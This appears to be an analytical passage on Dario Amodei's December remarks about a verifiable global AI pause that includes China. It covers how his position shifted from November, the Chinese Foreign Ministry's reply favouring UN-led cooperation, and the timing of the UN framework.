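The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying on 6 December that if a pause were global and verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances very low, especially of keeping a pause in place for long, "but we should try". He opposed a pause by the United States alone, but estimated that a global one could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

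In November he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that stopping would delay AI's benefits. A verifiable pause that included China would address the first concern but not the second. So he seems to have shifted somewhat, though only towards an agreement he does not expect to be reached.

He did expect a slowdown in which democracies used security and export measures to constrain China, while China limited its own AI because it threatened the Communist Party. China's new framework and the Qiushi essay make it plausible that China would limit its AI for that reason. But China would then face two constraints, American controls and its own rules, while the United States would face only one. A Chinese official who had objected to the September essay would find the same combination of controls and limits here.

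A Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 December whether China would agree to coordinated measures to slow AI. 第一财经's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) prints the full question, which mentioned the verifiable global pause but not the export measures. Mao Ning replied that China had noted the remarks. She said governments must "accurately gauge the appropriate level of regulation" and promptly improve measures to stop AI from getting out of control. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and said China supported detailed exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and similar bodies, leading to a global framework with broad consensus.

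Mao did not repeat Guo's warning about fearmongering, and she brought up loss of control herself. Her answer was milder than the one in September, but her question was easier because nobody asked her about chips. She gave no sign of what China would want in return for a pause, or whether it would let inspectors check one. China and India had stated their terms before they joined the ozone treaty, which is why the other parties could meet them.

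Her preference for the United Nations is consistent with China's long-standing objection to exclusive groups, and it would give trailing states a say that Amodei's coalition of democracies would not. The UN route would also be slow, since the framework on AI risk that Guterres called for at Bridgetown is not due until November 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm might be possible in six to 12 months, so on his estimate the framework would come too late even if it were finished on time.
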